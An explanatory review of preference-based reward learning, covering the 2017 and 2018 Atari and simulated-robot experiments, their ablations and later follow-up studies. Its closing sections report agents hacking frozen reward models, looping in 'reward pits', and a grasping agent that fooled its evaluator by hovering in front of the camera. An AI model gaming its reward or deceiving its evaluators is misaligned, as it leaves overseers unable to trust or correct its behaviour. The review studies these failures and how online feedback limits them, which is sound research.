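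In Enduro, human labels worked better than synthetic ones. The player has to overtake other cars, and an agent that steers at random rarely manages it, so A3C, the asynchronous version of the algorithm used for all the Atari agents, learns little from the game's score. Synthetic labels didn't help, because they rank clips by the same score. The contractors tended to prefer any clip in which the car was making progress towards passing another. Their instructions were only that the car should pass as many others as possible and not get passed. Because their preferences gave credit for partial progress, the agent had a reward it could learn from at the start, and it beat A3C and did about as well as DQN.

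This is better evidence for human shaping than the Ant result because the contractors were not following a rule the researchers had written, but it comes from only one run of one game.

The two laboratories described the results differently. Leike and colleagues, writing for DeepMind, said that in a couple of games "like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". In the paper, the agent improved substantially on Breakout but did not match reinforcement learning. The two accounts may be about different runs, since the Breakout scores of 20 and 50 come from synthetic labels and the DeepMind post is about teaching by people. Human labels reportedly did about as well as synthetic ones on "most" games, so Breakout may have been an exception. For Q*bert, where the agent was stuck on the first level, "failed to work at all" is a harsh but fair description.

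Leike and colleagues also called the Enduro result superhuman, a stronger claim than the paper makes. The paper only compares the agent with other algorithms.

### Three behaviours without a score

Matching a known score shows that the method works, but nobody needs human labels for a task that already has a score. Christiano and colleagues therefore used the same settings to teach three behaviours of their own choosing:

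- Hopper, the one-legged robot, learned to do a backflip, land upright and do another. This took 900 labels.
- Cheetah, which normally runs on two legs, learned to move forward on one. This took 800 labels.
- The Enduro car learned to keep level with other cars instead of passing them. This took about 1,300 labels and four million frames of play.

The Enduro agent stayed almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this behavior. Enduro's scenery changes during the race, so a reward model trained on one kind of scenery may score the same driving incorrectly in another.

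The backflip is the only one of the three with a hand-written reward for comparison. Researchers at OpenAI spent two hours writing one, and published it:

reward = b × (1 + 0.3h + 0.1w + 0.05s)

Here b is how fast the robot is rotating backwards, h is its height, and s is how fast it is sliding backwards. The term w multiplies the force at each joint by the joint's speed, so it is large when the joints are working hard in the direction they are moving. Because b multiplies everything else, a robot that isn't rotating gets no reward. The other terms increase the reward for rotating high up and with effort, but none of them measures whether the robot lands on its foot.

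The robot trained with a hand-written reward formula did a backflip, but OpenAI called the result "a lot less elegant" than the one trained on labels that took an evaluator less than an hour. Labelling also required less expertise, because an evaluator only has to recognise a backflip. Writing the formula required knowing which of the robot's sensor readings measures rotation and how strongly to weight height against effort.

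But this was one attempt at each approach, and the method's developers compared the two videos themselves. The formula is also only one line long, so writing one for a backflip was not really beyond a programmer. The case for labels is stronger for tasks like cleaning a table, where nobody knows what formula to start with, but the 2017 experiments included no such task.

Another limitation is that, for all three behaviours, the authors chose the goal, gave the labels and judged success from videos. The contractors' instructions mention keeping level in Enduro, but the paper credits the labels for all three behaviours to the authors. Judging their own results matters less for a backflip, which is hard to mistake, than for tasks where the camera angle can make a failure look like a success, as OpenAI found with a robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object. Lee and colleagues later got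 a Hopper to backflip with only 50 labels, but they also judged the results themselves.

### Clips against single steps

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the method mattered by removing them one at a time and training again. These tests, called *ablations*, used only synthetic labels, so they show what helps when the labels are perfect. The results are averages over five runs with 700 labels for each robot, and three runs with 5,500 labels for each Atari game. In one test, the researchers stopped collecting labels early, which sometimes led to strange behaviour, discussed in a later section.

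Clip length made a large difference. Comparing single steps instead of 1.5-second clips would have required many more labels for the robots to do equally well. The researchers could not run this test on Atari because the reward model there needs several frames at once. Longer clips gave more information per clip but less per frame, which makes sense because each comparison still yields only one choice, however much the evaluator watches.

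Lee and colleagues also got better results from longer clips than from single steps on their four-legged robot. *LEMUR* (2026), which trains agents on labels from several evaluators with different goals, compared clips of 50, 35 and 1 steps on a simulated cheetah, with 300 labels per evaluator. Agents trained on the shorter clips learned faster at first but stopped improving after about 200,000 steps, while those trained on 50-step clips overtook them and kept improving.

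### Choosing pairs and combining models

Choosing pairs by disagreement among the reward models brought no reliable benefit in 2017. The agents trained with only one reward model also got random pairs, because a single model leaves no disagreement to measure. Isolating the ensemble's effect therefore requires comparing them with agents that kept three models but chose pairs at random. Christiano and colleagues draw no conclusion about that effect.

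*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for this kind of learning, found a clearer benefit from asking about uncertain pairs on one hard task, a four-legged walking robot. Agents did better with these questions even though the simulated evaluator called more of those pairs ties. Choosing pairs to cover as many different situations as possible was no better than random choice.

Uncertain pairs also gave a small, consistent advantage in *LEMUR*, but clip length mattered far more. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) describes disagreement as the most common way to choose questions based on uncertainty.

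Asking more questions early in training does not seem to make much difference. *B-Pref* compared declining, constant and rising rates of labelling, with the same total number of labels, and found that in most environments neither the declining nor the rising rate did much better than the constant one. The method it tested explores before asking for any labels, so the early questions were already about varied behaviour. An agent that starts by acting randomly might benefit more from asking more questions early.

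### Comparisons against scores

Christiano and colleagues report that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons of clips than consistent scores. This was their main reason for using comparisons, particularly for the robots and the new behaviours, although they give no measurements of this difference. They did measure whether comparisons are also easier for the reward model to learn from.

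For this test, the program reported the true total reward of each clip, and the reward model learned to predict that number. On the robots, comparisons worked much better than these scores, even though a score contains more information than a choice between two clips. This is probably because rewards vary a lot in size, so a few large totals can dominate the training of a network that has to predict exact values. With comparisons, the network only has to predict a higher total for the better clip.

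The Atari games did not have this problem, because the researchers had reduced every reward to little more than its sign (positive, negative or zero). This would not work for the robots, whose training depends on how much faster one stride is than another. On Atari, comparisons and scores gave quite different results from game to game, but neither was better overall.

More recent work suggests that the trouble in 2017 came from predicting exact numbers, not from using scores. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) introduces R4, a method in which an evaluator sorts single clips into ordered grades and the reward model learns to put them in the same order. On six simulated robot tasks with a program as evaluator, R4 did at least as well as three comparison methods and ended with significantly higher returns on four tasks. The experiment counted one grade as equal to one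 comparison, but a comparison requires watching two clips, so R4's evaluator had half as much to watch.

R4's advantage over comparisons has not been shown with people. Eight participants also graded clips, and the resulting agents learned well, but that part of the study compared R4 only with another grading method. Participants used anywhere from 4 to 12 grades, which R4 can handle because it needs no fixed boundaries between grades. The study trained a separate reward model on each participant's grades, so it did not test what happens when several people grade clips for the same agent. In the 2017 experiments, several contractors often labelled the same run. Comparisons have an advantage there because the contractors don't have to agree on what each grade means.

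### What the feasibility claim rests on

Christiano and colleagues concluded that learning from human preferences can be scaled up economically to modern reinforcement learning, and that their reward model cuts the amount of interaction people must judge by roughly three orders of magnitude. The size of the reduction depends on what is counted. In a full Atari run, the agent takes about 180 steps for every step an evaluator sees and about 9,000 for every label, and the reported factor of roughly 1,000 falls between these two ratios.

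The broader claim rests on 15 benchmark tasks with human labels, each run only once. Reinforcement learning can succeed or fail on the same task depending on the random numbers it starts with, so the researchers averaged their other results over several runs. One run per task is enough to show that the method can work with human labels, since all eight robots are very unlikely to have come close to the standard by chance. But it doesn't establish how much better human labels were than the program's on Ant, or how much worse they were on Q*bert. On Hopper, progress was irregular because one contractor departed from the labelling schedule, and there were no other runs to average this out.

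One of the authors labelled Reacher and Cheetah because time was short, and the authors labelled all three new behaviours. They knew how the algorithm used their answers and could have favoured clips that would help it learn. Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm labelled the other 13 benchmark tasks, including every Atari game. By comparison, a review cited in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* found that fewer than half of the algorithms of this kind proposed between 2012 and 2024 had been tested on people other than their authors.

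Testing with real people matters partly because people make mistakes, and success with synthetic labels alone is weak evidence that a method will cope with them. In *B-Pref*, a simulated evaluator gave the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, and as a result both a rebuilt version of the 2017 method and its successor PEBBLE often did poorly. According to *B-Pref*, the reward model in that test used the plain Bradley-Terry formula, without the allowance for random answers that Christiano and colleagues had included. A similar remedy, training on slightly softened labels, did not help. The 2017 contractors surely made mistakes too, but most of the agents they trained still learned, so human error rates don't always prevent learning.

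### Rahtz's reproduction

Two of the three NIPS reviewers thought the contribution was small. One called it a trivial extension of existing methods and saw no major difficulties in applying them to larger problems. Rahtz's experience rebuilding the system suggests the difficulties were considerable.

OpenAI's *Gathering human feedback* describes RL-Teacher, an open-source version of the system with a reward model, example agents and a web page for giving labels. Excluding the agents, it has fewer than 1,000 lines of code. Rahtz wrote a separate implementation to learn, and aimed for three results. In the simplest, an agent moved a dot to the middle of a square, and in the second, an agent learned Pong, both using synthetic labels. In the third, an agent learned from human labels to keep level with the other cars in Enduro.

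All three worked. Enduro had a time limit so that the weather never changed, which avoided the confusion Christiano and colleagues had reported. Rahtz didn't attempt the robots or the other Atari games, so the reproduction confirms that an outsider could get the method to work but leaves most of the 2017 scores unchecked.

It also served as an accidental ablation. Rahtz used one reward model instead of three, chose pairs at random, asked for labels at a constant rate, and left out both the penalty on large weights and the allowance for random answers. Early trials had suggested that random pairs made success more likely. None of the original features that Rahtz changed or left out was necessary for the three tasks, but normalising the reward was essential.

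According to *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz expected the project to take three months of spare time, but it took eight, plus about $850 of rented computing. Most of the work was debugging. Getting the dot to work took four times as long as writing the first version of the program. Pong took up to ten hours of training before the agent beat the computer every time, so an idea tried in the evening might not give a result until morning.

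Near the end, Rahtz went back to the settings that had solved the dot task and ran them unchanged three more times. Only one of these runs succeeded.

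## 2018: adding demonstrations

The 2017 agents started from random play, and evaluators could only choose between clips of the agents' own play. Ibarz and colleagues, three of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, saw two problems with this. First, the agent may not explore enough. If it never leaves the first room of a game, evaluators see only clips of that room and can't express a preference for anything beyond it. Second, labels carry little information. A clear choice between two clips gives at most one bit, and the researchers estimated that a person could supply only a few hundred bits an hour this way.

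To fix this, they started the agent from recordings of a skilled person playing the game. A recording holds one of 18 joystick actions for each step, which is at most 4.2 bits, and there are about 15 steps a second. The real figure is far lower because a player who is moving left will usually still be moving left at the next step. Even so, a few minutes of play can take the agent through rooms it would almost never reach by chance.

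### Imitation with a margin

The recordings and the learning algorithm came from earlier work at DeepMind. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduced DQfD, a version of DQN that learns from a person's play as well as its own. The 2017 agents received the game's true reward, which the 2018 agents did not.

DQN's network estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in situation s. This is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and the best available actions afterwards. The agent normally takes the action with the highest value. Ordinary training moves Q(s, a) towards the reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the best action in the next situation.

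This kind of training goes wrong on recordings alone. If the player always jumps over a gap, the network has no data about walking into it, and its value for walking may happen to be absurdly high. The update for the previous step looks for the best next action, picks up this arbitrary number and passes it back to earlier steps. DQfD prevents this with a *margin loss*:

loss = max [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, d)

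Here d is the demonstrator's action, and the maximum is over all actions. The margin m(a) is zero for d and a positive constant, set to 1 by Ibarz and colleagues, for every other action. Suppose the demonstrator jumped, and the network's values are 2.0 for jumping, 1.5 for walking and 0.4 for standing still. With the margin added, walking has the highest value, 2.5, so the loss is 2.5 − 2.0 = 0.5. Training moves the values apart until jumping leads every other action by at least 1. The loss is then zero, and the agent prefers the demonstrator's action.

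Hester and colleagues tried removing this loss on Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert. The agent then started with much lower scores and improved more slowly.

The margin of 1 is twenty times the standard deviation of a single step's reward, which the 2018 system normalises to 0.05. A demonstrated action can therefore keep the highest value even where the reward model gives another action a somewhat higher reward.

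The demonstrations also stay in use throughout training. The replay buffer keeps the agent's latest million steps and all the demonstrated steps, and it samples the demonstrated steps more often than it would based on their usefulness for learning alone.

### Why the agent pretrains twice

Training follows this order:

1. The policy trains on the demonstrations alone for 20,000 batches.
2. The policy plays the game. The program picks 500 random pairs of clips from this play, and an evaluator labels them.
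3. The reward model trains on these labels for 50,000 batches.
4. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, with rewards from the reward model.
5. The main training begins and lasts 500 rounds. In each round, the policy plays 100,000 steps with a fixed reward model, the evaluator labels some of the new clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches.

The policy has to imitate the demonstrations first because the first clips come from its play. But DQN's ordinary updates need a reward for every demonstrated step, and the untrained reward model returns small random numbers. Ibarz and colleagues accept this noise as a form of regularisation, then repeat the pretraining once the reward model has had some training.

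The reward model is nearly the same as in 2017, with a few more measures to keep it from memorising the labels, such as adding random noise to the pixels. The program now keeps every label, whereas in 2017 it kept only the latest 3,000.

Synthetic labels arrived after every round, but people labelled in batches about every six hours, or every 12 rounds. The policy could therefore train for more than a million steps before new human labels reached the reward model. At that pace, a full run takes about ten days.

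### Automatic labels

In some runs, the program created extra labels from the demonstrations. It paired every clip from the first batch with a random clip of the demonstrator's play and labeled the demonstrator's clip as better without asking the evaluator. The first batch had 500 pairs, or 1,000 clips, so this added 1,000 labels to the evaluator's 500.

This is close to inverse reinforcement learning, because the reward model learns to favour whatever distinguishes the demonstrator's play from the agent's. It works if the demonstrator is much better than a newly pretrained agent. An individual label can still be wrong, for example when the demonstrator's clip shows them losing a life.

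The automatic labels raised scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the three games where exploration is hardest. They were essential in Private Eye, where training on the evaluator's labels alone badly damaged what the agent had learned by imitation. They made no significant difference in most other games, but they lowered the score in Breakout. Good Breakout players tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces behind it and breaks many blocks. The demonstrator never did this, but the automatic labels still ranked the demonstrator's play above the agent's.

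Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, call training on demonstrations first and preferences second the current standard approach. Their alternative, LEOPARD, uses both throughout training and ranks the demonstrations above everything the agent does, including its later behaviour. On four simulated tasks with synthetic feedback, LEOPARD clearly beat a baseline that learned a reward from demonstrations and then adjusted it with preferences.

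The 2018 method also pretrains the policy, which that baseline does not. The baseline's demonstrations were also unusually good, because they came from agents already trained on the true reward, so it was reasonable to rank them above all future behaviour. With the 2018 Breakout recordings, the same rule would keep training the reward model to prefer the demonstrator's play long after the agent had become the better player.

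### Nine games and four label schedules

Ibarz and colleagues used six of the seven games from 2017, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no demonstrations for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where an agent is unlikely to find the rewards by chance. The demonstrator, an expert game tester, played each game three to nine times. The recordings run from about 12 minutes in Breakout to 84 minutes in Q*bert.

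The experiments compared four kinds of training: imitation only, labels only, demonstrations with labels, and demonstrations with both ordinary and automatic labels. All but imitation were tested with 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels from the evaluator. Agents played for 50 million steps, and the results with synthetic labels are averages over three runs. People provided labels only for the setup that combined demonstrations with ordinary labels, and only in the 6,800-label and 3,400-label versions. The 6,800-label version had one run per game with human labels.

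### Where labels alone failed

Without demonstrations, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many labels they had. Points are so rare in these games that a high proportion of the synthetic labels are ties.

The main obstacle in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye was reaching rewards, rather than learning from labels. Hester and colleagues trained a similar agent on the true reward without demonstrations, and it averaged 0.1 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 154 in Private Eye. An agent that almost never reaches a reward learns almost nothing from it, whether the reward comes from the game or from a model. In Hero, more labels did not help without demonstrations either, but the agent trained on the true reward reached about 22,000 points, so learning from labels must have made that game harder.

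Q*bert also gained a lot from demonstrations. The agent did better with demonstrations and 1,133 labels than with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. A fifth of the recordings, typically a single game, improved results significantly, and half did about as well as all of them. Demonstrations made no significant difference in BeamRider, Breakout and Pong, and they hurt performance in Enduro and possibly in Seaquest.

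### The scores

The table compares the agents with the tester. Both columns with labels use 6,800 synthetic labels, and the "demonstrations and labels" column includes the automatic labels. The imitation figures come from Hester and colleagues, who used the same recordings.

| Game | Tester's average | Imitation only | Labels only | Demonstrations and labels | Demonstrations and true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
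| BeamRider | 16,204 | 366 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 4 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
| Enduro | 641 | 135 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 5,903 | not listed | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 576 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | −20 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 43,048 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q*bert | 89,210 | 5,134 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
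| Seaquest | 74,374 | 196 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

Replacing the true reward with labels lowered the score in most games. The agent kept about two-thirds of the score in Montezuma's Revenge and Q*bert, a third in Hero and a twenty-fifth in Seaquest. It outscored the agent with the true reward in only two games. In Pong, Hester and colleagues' agent had done worse with demonstrations than without them (11 against 17), so its low score may be due more to the tester, who usually lost, than to the reward. In Private Eye, the true reward did not raise the score above imitation alone. The agent with labels scored about 9,000 points more, but only with the automatic labels.

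Ibarz and colleagues point out that the comparison favors DQfD, which receives a reward at every step, while their evaluator judges at most 340,000 steps, under 1 percent of their agent's play. They add that DQfD would do very badly if it saw the reward on only 1 percent of steps, though they give no scores for this. That test would favor their agent, unless DQfD could also train a model on those steps to predict the missing rewards.

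In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that shoots enemies and collects divers, and it has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The agents with learned rewards never learned to surface. The researchers had hidden the end of each game from the agents and replaced it with a small penalty, which the agents could more than make up for by staying down and shooting for longer. Bringing a full load of divers to the surface earns much more than shooting, but labels convey such differences poorly. A clip worth 100 points and a clip worth 11 get the same label when compared with one worth 10. The reward model can learn that the 100-point clip is much better only if it also gets comparisons with rewards in between.

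The best agents scored far below the tester in several games. The agent trained on demonstrations and labels earned 9 percent of the tester's average score in Montezuma's Revenge and 16 percent in Q*bert. The agent trained on the true reward was also far behind in both, so much of the gap comes from the learning algorithm rather than the labels.

Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro. This means only that the agents beat one tester, who averaged −8 in Pong and never did better than a draw. Breakout could also count, since the agent's average of 85 is slightly above the tester's best score of 79. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) do count it in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*.

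The comparison with imitation has a similar discrepancy. The abstract of Ibarz and colleagues' paper reports that the method beats imitation in seven of the nine games, but the results section reports that it wins in every game except Private Eye, which makes eight. The discussion section links the figure of seven to runs with about 1,000 labels, so the abstract may be describing the smallest schedule and the results section the larger ones. The paper doesn't explain the difference. In either case, imitation was easy to beat, since it scored far below the tester in every game and lost nearly every point in Pong.

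### When the demonstrator is worse than the agent

In Enduro, the agent scored 1,600 with labels only and 1,200 with demonstrations added. The tester averaged 641, and the trained agents beat that score in every version of the experiment. The margin loss therefore kept training the agent to imitate driving worse than its own. Additional labels raised the score only when no demonstrations were used.

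The agent also did not need demonstrations to solve the exploration problem in Enduro. The 2017 agent had scored 0 there with synthetic labels, but switching to a DQN-based algorithm in 2018 was enough to fix this.

A reviewer of the paper by Ibarz and colleagues asked what happens if the demonstrations are poor and the buffer keeps them forever. Brown, Goo and colleagues went further, arguing that the margin loss favours the demonstrator's actions over better alternatives. They blamed this loss for agents often performing much worse than the demonstrator despite thousands of labels.

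The criticism fits Enduro, but it doesn't explain the low scores elsewhere. Hester and colleagues used the same kind of loss with the true reward, and their agents beat the tester's best demonstration in 14 of 42 games, so the loss can hold an agent back but doesn't set a firm limit on its score. In Hero, one of the 14, their agent averaged 106,000 against a best demonstration of 99,320. The agent trained with the learned reward reached only 35,000, so the main weakness in Hero must have been the reward.

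### What people rewarded

The human evaluators were again contractors told to judge only what happened in the clips. Their labels led to about the same results as synthetic labels in most games. The results were better in BeamRider, probably because people gave credit for steps towards a reward, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge.

Ibarz and colleagues found that human labelers made mistakes on 5 to 10 percent of labels. To see how much this mattered, they had the program give wrong labels on purpose at various rates. Errors at the human rate had little effect in most games but considerably hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. Few pairs in that game show any reward, so each informative label presumably matters more.

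The rest of the problem was that people's preferences differed from the game's score. In Pong and Breakout, the evaluator cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. The reward model learned this preference, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by letting the ball past to set up an easy hit when play restarted. If the contractors received the 2017 game descriptions, the mention of hitting the ball in the Breakout description may explain the preference in that game, but the Pong description was about scoring.

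In Montezuma's Revenge, the evaluator marked clips down when the character died, although the game takes no points away for a death. The agent must cross pits and avoid skulls to earn anything, so it risks dying whenever it tries. Penalizing deaths, which most people would find natural, discouraged these necessary attempts, and with rewards far away, the policy became passive.

Ibarz and colleagues had expected people to do better than the program in such games by encouraging the agent when it set off in a promising direction. The contractors did prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in particular directions, but this created "reward pits", places where the agent kept repeating the same fruitless movement. The reward model takes four frames at a time and has no memory, so it gives the same reward to an agent approaching a ladder for the first time as to one that has been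 stepping back and forth in front of it for an hour.

The paper takes this as support for an earlier finding that people are bad at shaping rewards, and cites work by MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues. This is a rather negative reading of their work. Their paper *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), which introduced COACH, argues that feedback tied to the agent's current behaviour makes useful training strategies possible. Problems arise when a program treats such feedback as a fixed reward.

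It is also possible that the evaluators were not at fault. If people judge clips by regret, as Knox and colleagues proposed, the 2018 reward model would have treated a judgment about the agent's decisions as a reward collected at that spot. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines this kind of error. Nobody has tested this explanation on the 2018 labels, and it wouldn't account for an evaluator who valued hitting the ball above winning the point.

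Most of the experiments used synthetic labels, generated by a program instead of a person, which has its own drawbacks. One reviewer asked whether a program that distinguishes between 23 and 24 points is a reasonable substitute for a person. In Enduro, points build up continuously with the car's speed, so the program often chose between two nearly identical clips based on a single point. The reward model could not reproduce these choices, and its loss stayed at more than four times the lowest possible value. It still learned that crashes are bad, and the agent drove well.

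People also missed small differences. In Q*bert, their labels did not reflect whether the agent had covered one tile or two during a clip. But over 1,000 steps, the reward model trained on those labels agreed well with the game's score. Human labels had failed in this game in 2017, but the later result suggests that people can judge short clips of it well enough to train an agent that starts with some idea of how to play.

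### How much of a behavioural prior?

Pretraining on demonstrations gave the 2018 agents only a weak prior, because the networks started with random weights and learned from a few games played by one person. The resulting behaviour was poor in most games. Pretraining mattered in Montezuma's Revenge because even a bad imitation of the tester, averaging 576 points, reaches some rewards, which gives the evaluator something to compare.

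If this were the whole benefit, the agent would need the demonstrations only at the start. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by phasing out the margin loss. Performance improved in Enduro, as they had hoped, but dropped in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye as the loss faded. The demonstrated steps were still in the replay buffer and the evaluator was still giving labels, but this was not enough for the agent to keep what it had learned by imitation. The paper gives no scores for these runs.

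The earlier DQfD experiments also suggest that in the hardest games the agent needs demonstrations throughout training, not just at the start. The replay buffer samples a step more often when the network's prediction for it is poor, and in these games Hester and colleagues found that the share of sampled steps that came from demonstrations grew over time. They suggest that the demonstrations become more useful as the agent reaches new screens. An agent that started with demonstrations in its buffer, but without pretraining or a margin loss, did much worse in Montezuma's Revenge.

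Learning from demonstrations was also fragile. Ibarz and colleagues once accidentally blanked out the score in slightly different places in the recordings and in the agent's view of the game. This mismatch reduced scores to zero in the games that depended most on demonstrations. Adding noise and stronger regularisation to make the agent less sensitive only hurt its performance. A person who had learned to play from the recordings would hardly notice such a change, so the network had probably learned to associate actions with particular images rather than anything general about the game.

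A second reviewer wondered whether people's time would be better spent recording more demonstrations than giving labels. The paper does not compare the two directly, but half the recordings worked about as well as all of them, which suggests that more play by the same tester would have added little. Labels kept helping in the games that relied on demonstrations. By the paper's estimate, combining demonstrations with labels typically halved the human time needed to reach a given score across the whole set of games.

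It also matters that the agent copied the tester's actions and did not only learn a reward from them. T-REX, introduced by Brown, Goo and colleagues, trains a reward model to reproduce the ranking of 12 demonstrations, then trains a new policy from scratch on that reward without imitating any actions. With demonstrations from weak, partly trained agents, it beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games, and its Q*bert score of about 32,000 was more than twice that of the 2018 agent. The exception was Hero, where it scored 0. It also scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, with demonstrations from novice human players whose best game scored 2,600 points. The learned reward may have been poor in these games, so the lack of imitation is not the only possible cause. But a policy that starts at random has to reach the places where even a good reward model would give any reward, and in Montezuma's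 Revenge an agent with the true reward and no demonstrations could not do that either.

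## 2017 to 2025: what happens when the feedback stops

The agents in the 2017 and 2018 experiments normally received new labels throughout training. This *online feedback* requires an evaluator for as long as the agent learns. Researchers have tested what happens without it, either by stopping the labels early or by using a finished reward model to train a new agent.

### The endless Pong rally

In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the labels at the beginning of training. For Atari, the reward model got 5,000 synthetic labels instead of the usual 5,500, but none covered the agent's later play. The agents did poorly. In Pong, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and their rallies could repeat the same sequence of shots forever.

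The timing of the labels probably explains this. A paddle that moves at random loses nearly every point, so clips of early play show many lost points and hardly any won ones. A reward model can learn from these clips that letting the ball past is bad, but not much about getting it past the opponent. More generally, Christiano and colleagues write that the situations an agent visits change as it learns, so a reward model trained on early play captures only part of the true reward. If the reward is −1 for losing a point and 0 for winning one, an endless rally is worth as much as winning every point, and it is safer because every new serve is another chance to miss.

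Leike and colleagues give a different explanation. After the labels stop, the agent keeps exploring and reaches situations no label covers. The reward model overestimates the reward for some of them, and the agent learns whatever behaviour earns those rewards. On this account, the reward model overvalued rallying rather than only failing to value winning. The published results don't show which happened in Pong. The remedy depends on the cause, because more varied early labels might supply a missing part of the goal but might not prevent overestimates, which can occur wherever the agent explores next.

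### Why training finds the overestimates

A reward model's errors can do harm even if they average zero. Suppose an agent can choose among 100 unfamiliar behaviours, all with a true reward of zero, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the 100 predictions will be about 2.5 on average, and training favours the behaviour that receives it. With 10,000 behaviours, the highest prediction averages about 3.9. A learning algorithm that searches more thoroughly can therefore end up with a larger error.

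Online feedback corrects these errors because the new labels cover what the agent is doing now. If the reward model overestimates a behaviour, the agent produces clips of it, evaluators rate them lower, and the predicted reward falls. Underestimates are more likely to persist because the agent avoids those behaviours and produces no clips of them. The reward model therefore becomes accurate mainly in situations its agent has visited.

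Early data are sometimes enough to train the reward model. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) describes a test on simulated control tasks in which the researchers froze the reward model (stopped updating it) when the agent switched from random exploration to a learned policy. In only one run, the predicted return rose far above anything the agent could achieve while its real performance collapsed, so the average barely changed.

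### Freezing a successful reward model

Ibarz and colleagues tested reward models that were much more likely to work. For each of their nine games, they froze the reward model from the best run with 6,800 synthetic labels and used it to train a new agent for 50 million steps.

In none of the games did a new agent trained on a finished reward model do significantly better than agents that had trained alongside a changing one, even though sensible, unchanging rewards from the start should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, it did much worse. As training went on, its predicted reward rose dramatically and its game score collapsed. The new agent presumably still had the demonstrations, since without them it would not have scored in Montezuma's Revenge. If so, training it to copy the tester's actions did not prevent the collapse.

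In most games, these reward models' predictions agreed reasonably well with the true reward, especially over stretches of 1,000 steps. They agreed less closely over 25 steps, and Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes to this, because an agent can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong time. Suppose the reward model gives a reward when the character gets close to a key, just before the game awards the points. In normal play the totals still agree. But an agent that keeps stepping towards the key and back can collect the predicted reward repeatedly without picking the key up. Reward shaping like this helps an agent learn with online feedback but can do harm without it.

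### What online feedback prevented

Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when they froze the reward model, and they concluded that online feedback effectively prevents it in Atari games. Even with online feedback, however, the game score sometimes fell for a while as the predicted reward rose, particularly when the labels contained mistakes.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) gives the same reason for collecting labels during training: a user can spot and correct attempts to exploit the reward model. It adds that the agent should ideally help decide when it needs feedback, for example when the reward model's predictions are uncertain, because timely labels could otherwise be too expensive to provide.

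The frozen-model test made two changes at once, stopping the labels and starting a new agent. Ibarz and colleagues do not report what happens if the original agent continues training on its own frozen reward model. That agent might have kept playing well because it had already learned a good policy, or it might have found the same loopholes later. The 2017 ablation leaves this open too, because its labels covered only early play.

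The conclusion is also less certain when humans give the feedback. The "reward pits" that trapped agents and the Pong agents that sometimes let the ball past both resulted from human labels collected throughout training. Ibarz and colleagues discuss these as failures of reward shaping, but both could also count as reward hacking that online feedback failed to stop. Fresh labels also don't help if they are wrong, as when a grasping agent fooled its evaluator by hovering in front of the camera (DeepMind, 2020).

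### Rewards that cannot train a second agent

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) devoted a whole study, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, to the frozen-model test, which had taken up about half a page of the 2018 paper. They trained an agent and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new agent from a random start. Then they measured both agents by the true reward.

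McKinney and colleagues' main experiment used a simulated cheetah and 2,000 synthetic labels, spread evenly over 50 rounds. They kept the number of labels fixed and varied the original agent's total training from 1 million to 8 million steps, or from 20,000 to 160,000 steps per round. For each amount of training, they did ten runs and trained five new agents on each of the resulting reward models.

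More training improved the original agents but made the new ones worse. Judging by the original agents' scores, as most earlier studies had done, would have meant picking the wrong reward models.

The labelled clips may explain this. In an example from the 8-million-step runs, most clips showed a cheetah that was already running well, while in a 1-million-step example they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained mostly on good running overfits to it and guides a new agent poorly, because a new agent starts by flailing. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, the 2017 Atari reward models may have had the same weakness, because that system discarded its oldest labels, including those on random play. The explanation fits the 2018 failures less well, because the system then kept every label.

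Another experiment used a 20-by-20 grid, divided into two rooms by a wall with a narrow gap. The agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. Because the original agents spent most of their time there, few labels covered the outside room, and the reward model could wrongly give squares in it a high reward. When McKinney and colleagues used a single reward model, some new agents did much better than the originals, but almost as many did much worse, earning close to nothing.

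With the average of five reward models, every new agent did at least as well as its original. Averaging helps because the models tend to make different mistakes where there are no labels. If the five models' errors were independent, the error of their average would typically be about 45 percent as large as a single model's.

Using an ensemble of five reward models made almost no difference to the original agents. But the ablations by Christiano and colleagues measured only agents trained alongside their reward models, so they could not have revealed the ensemble's benefit when the reward models are frozen. Ibarz and colleagues used a single reward model instead of an ensemble, which may have made their frozen test harder to pass.

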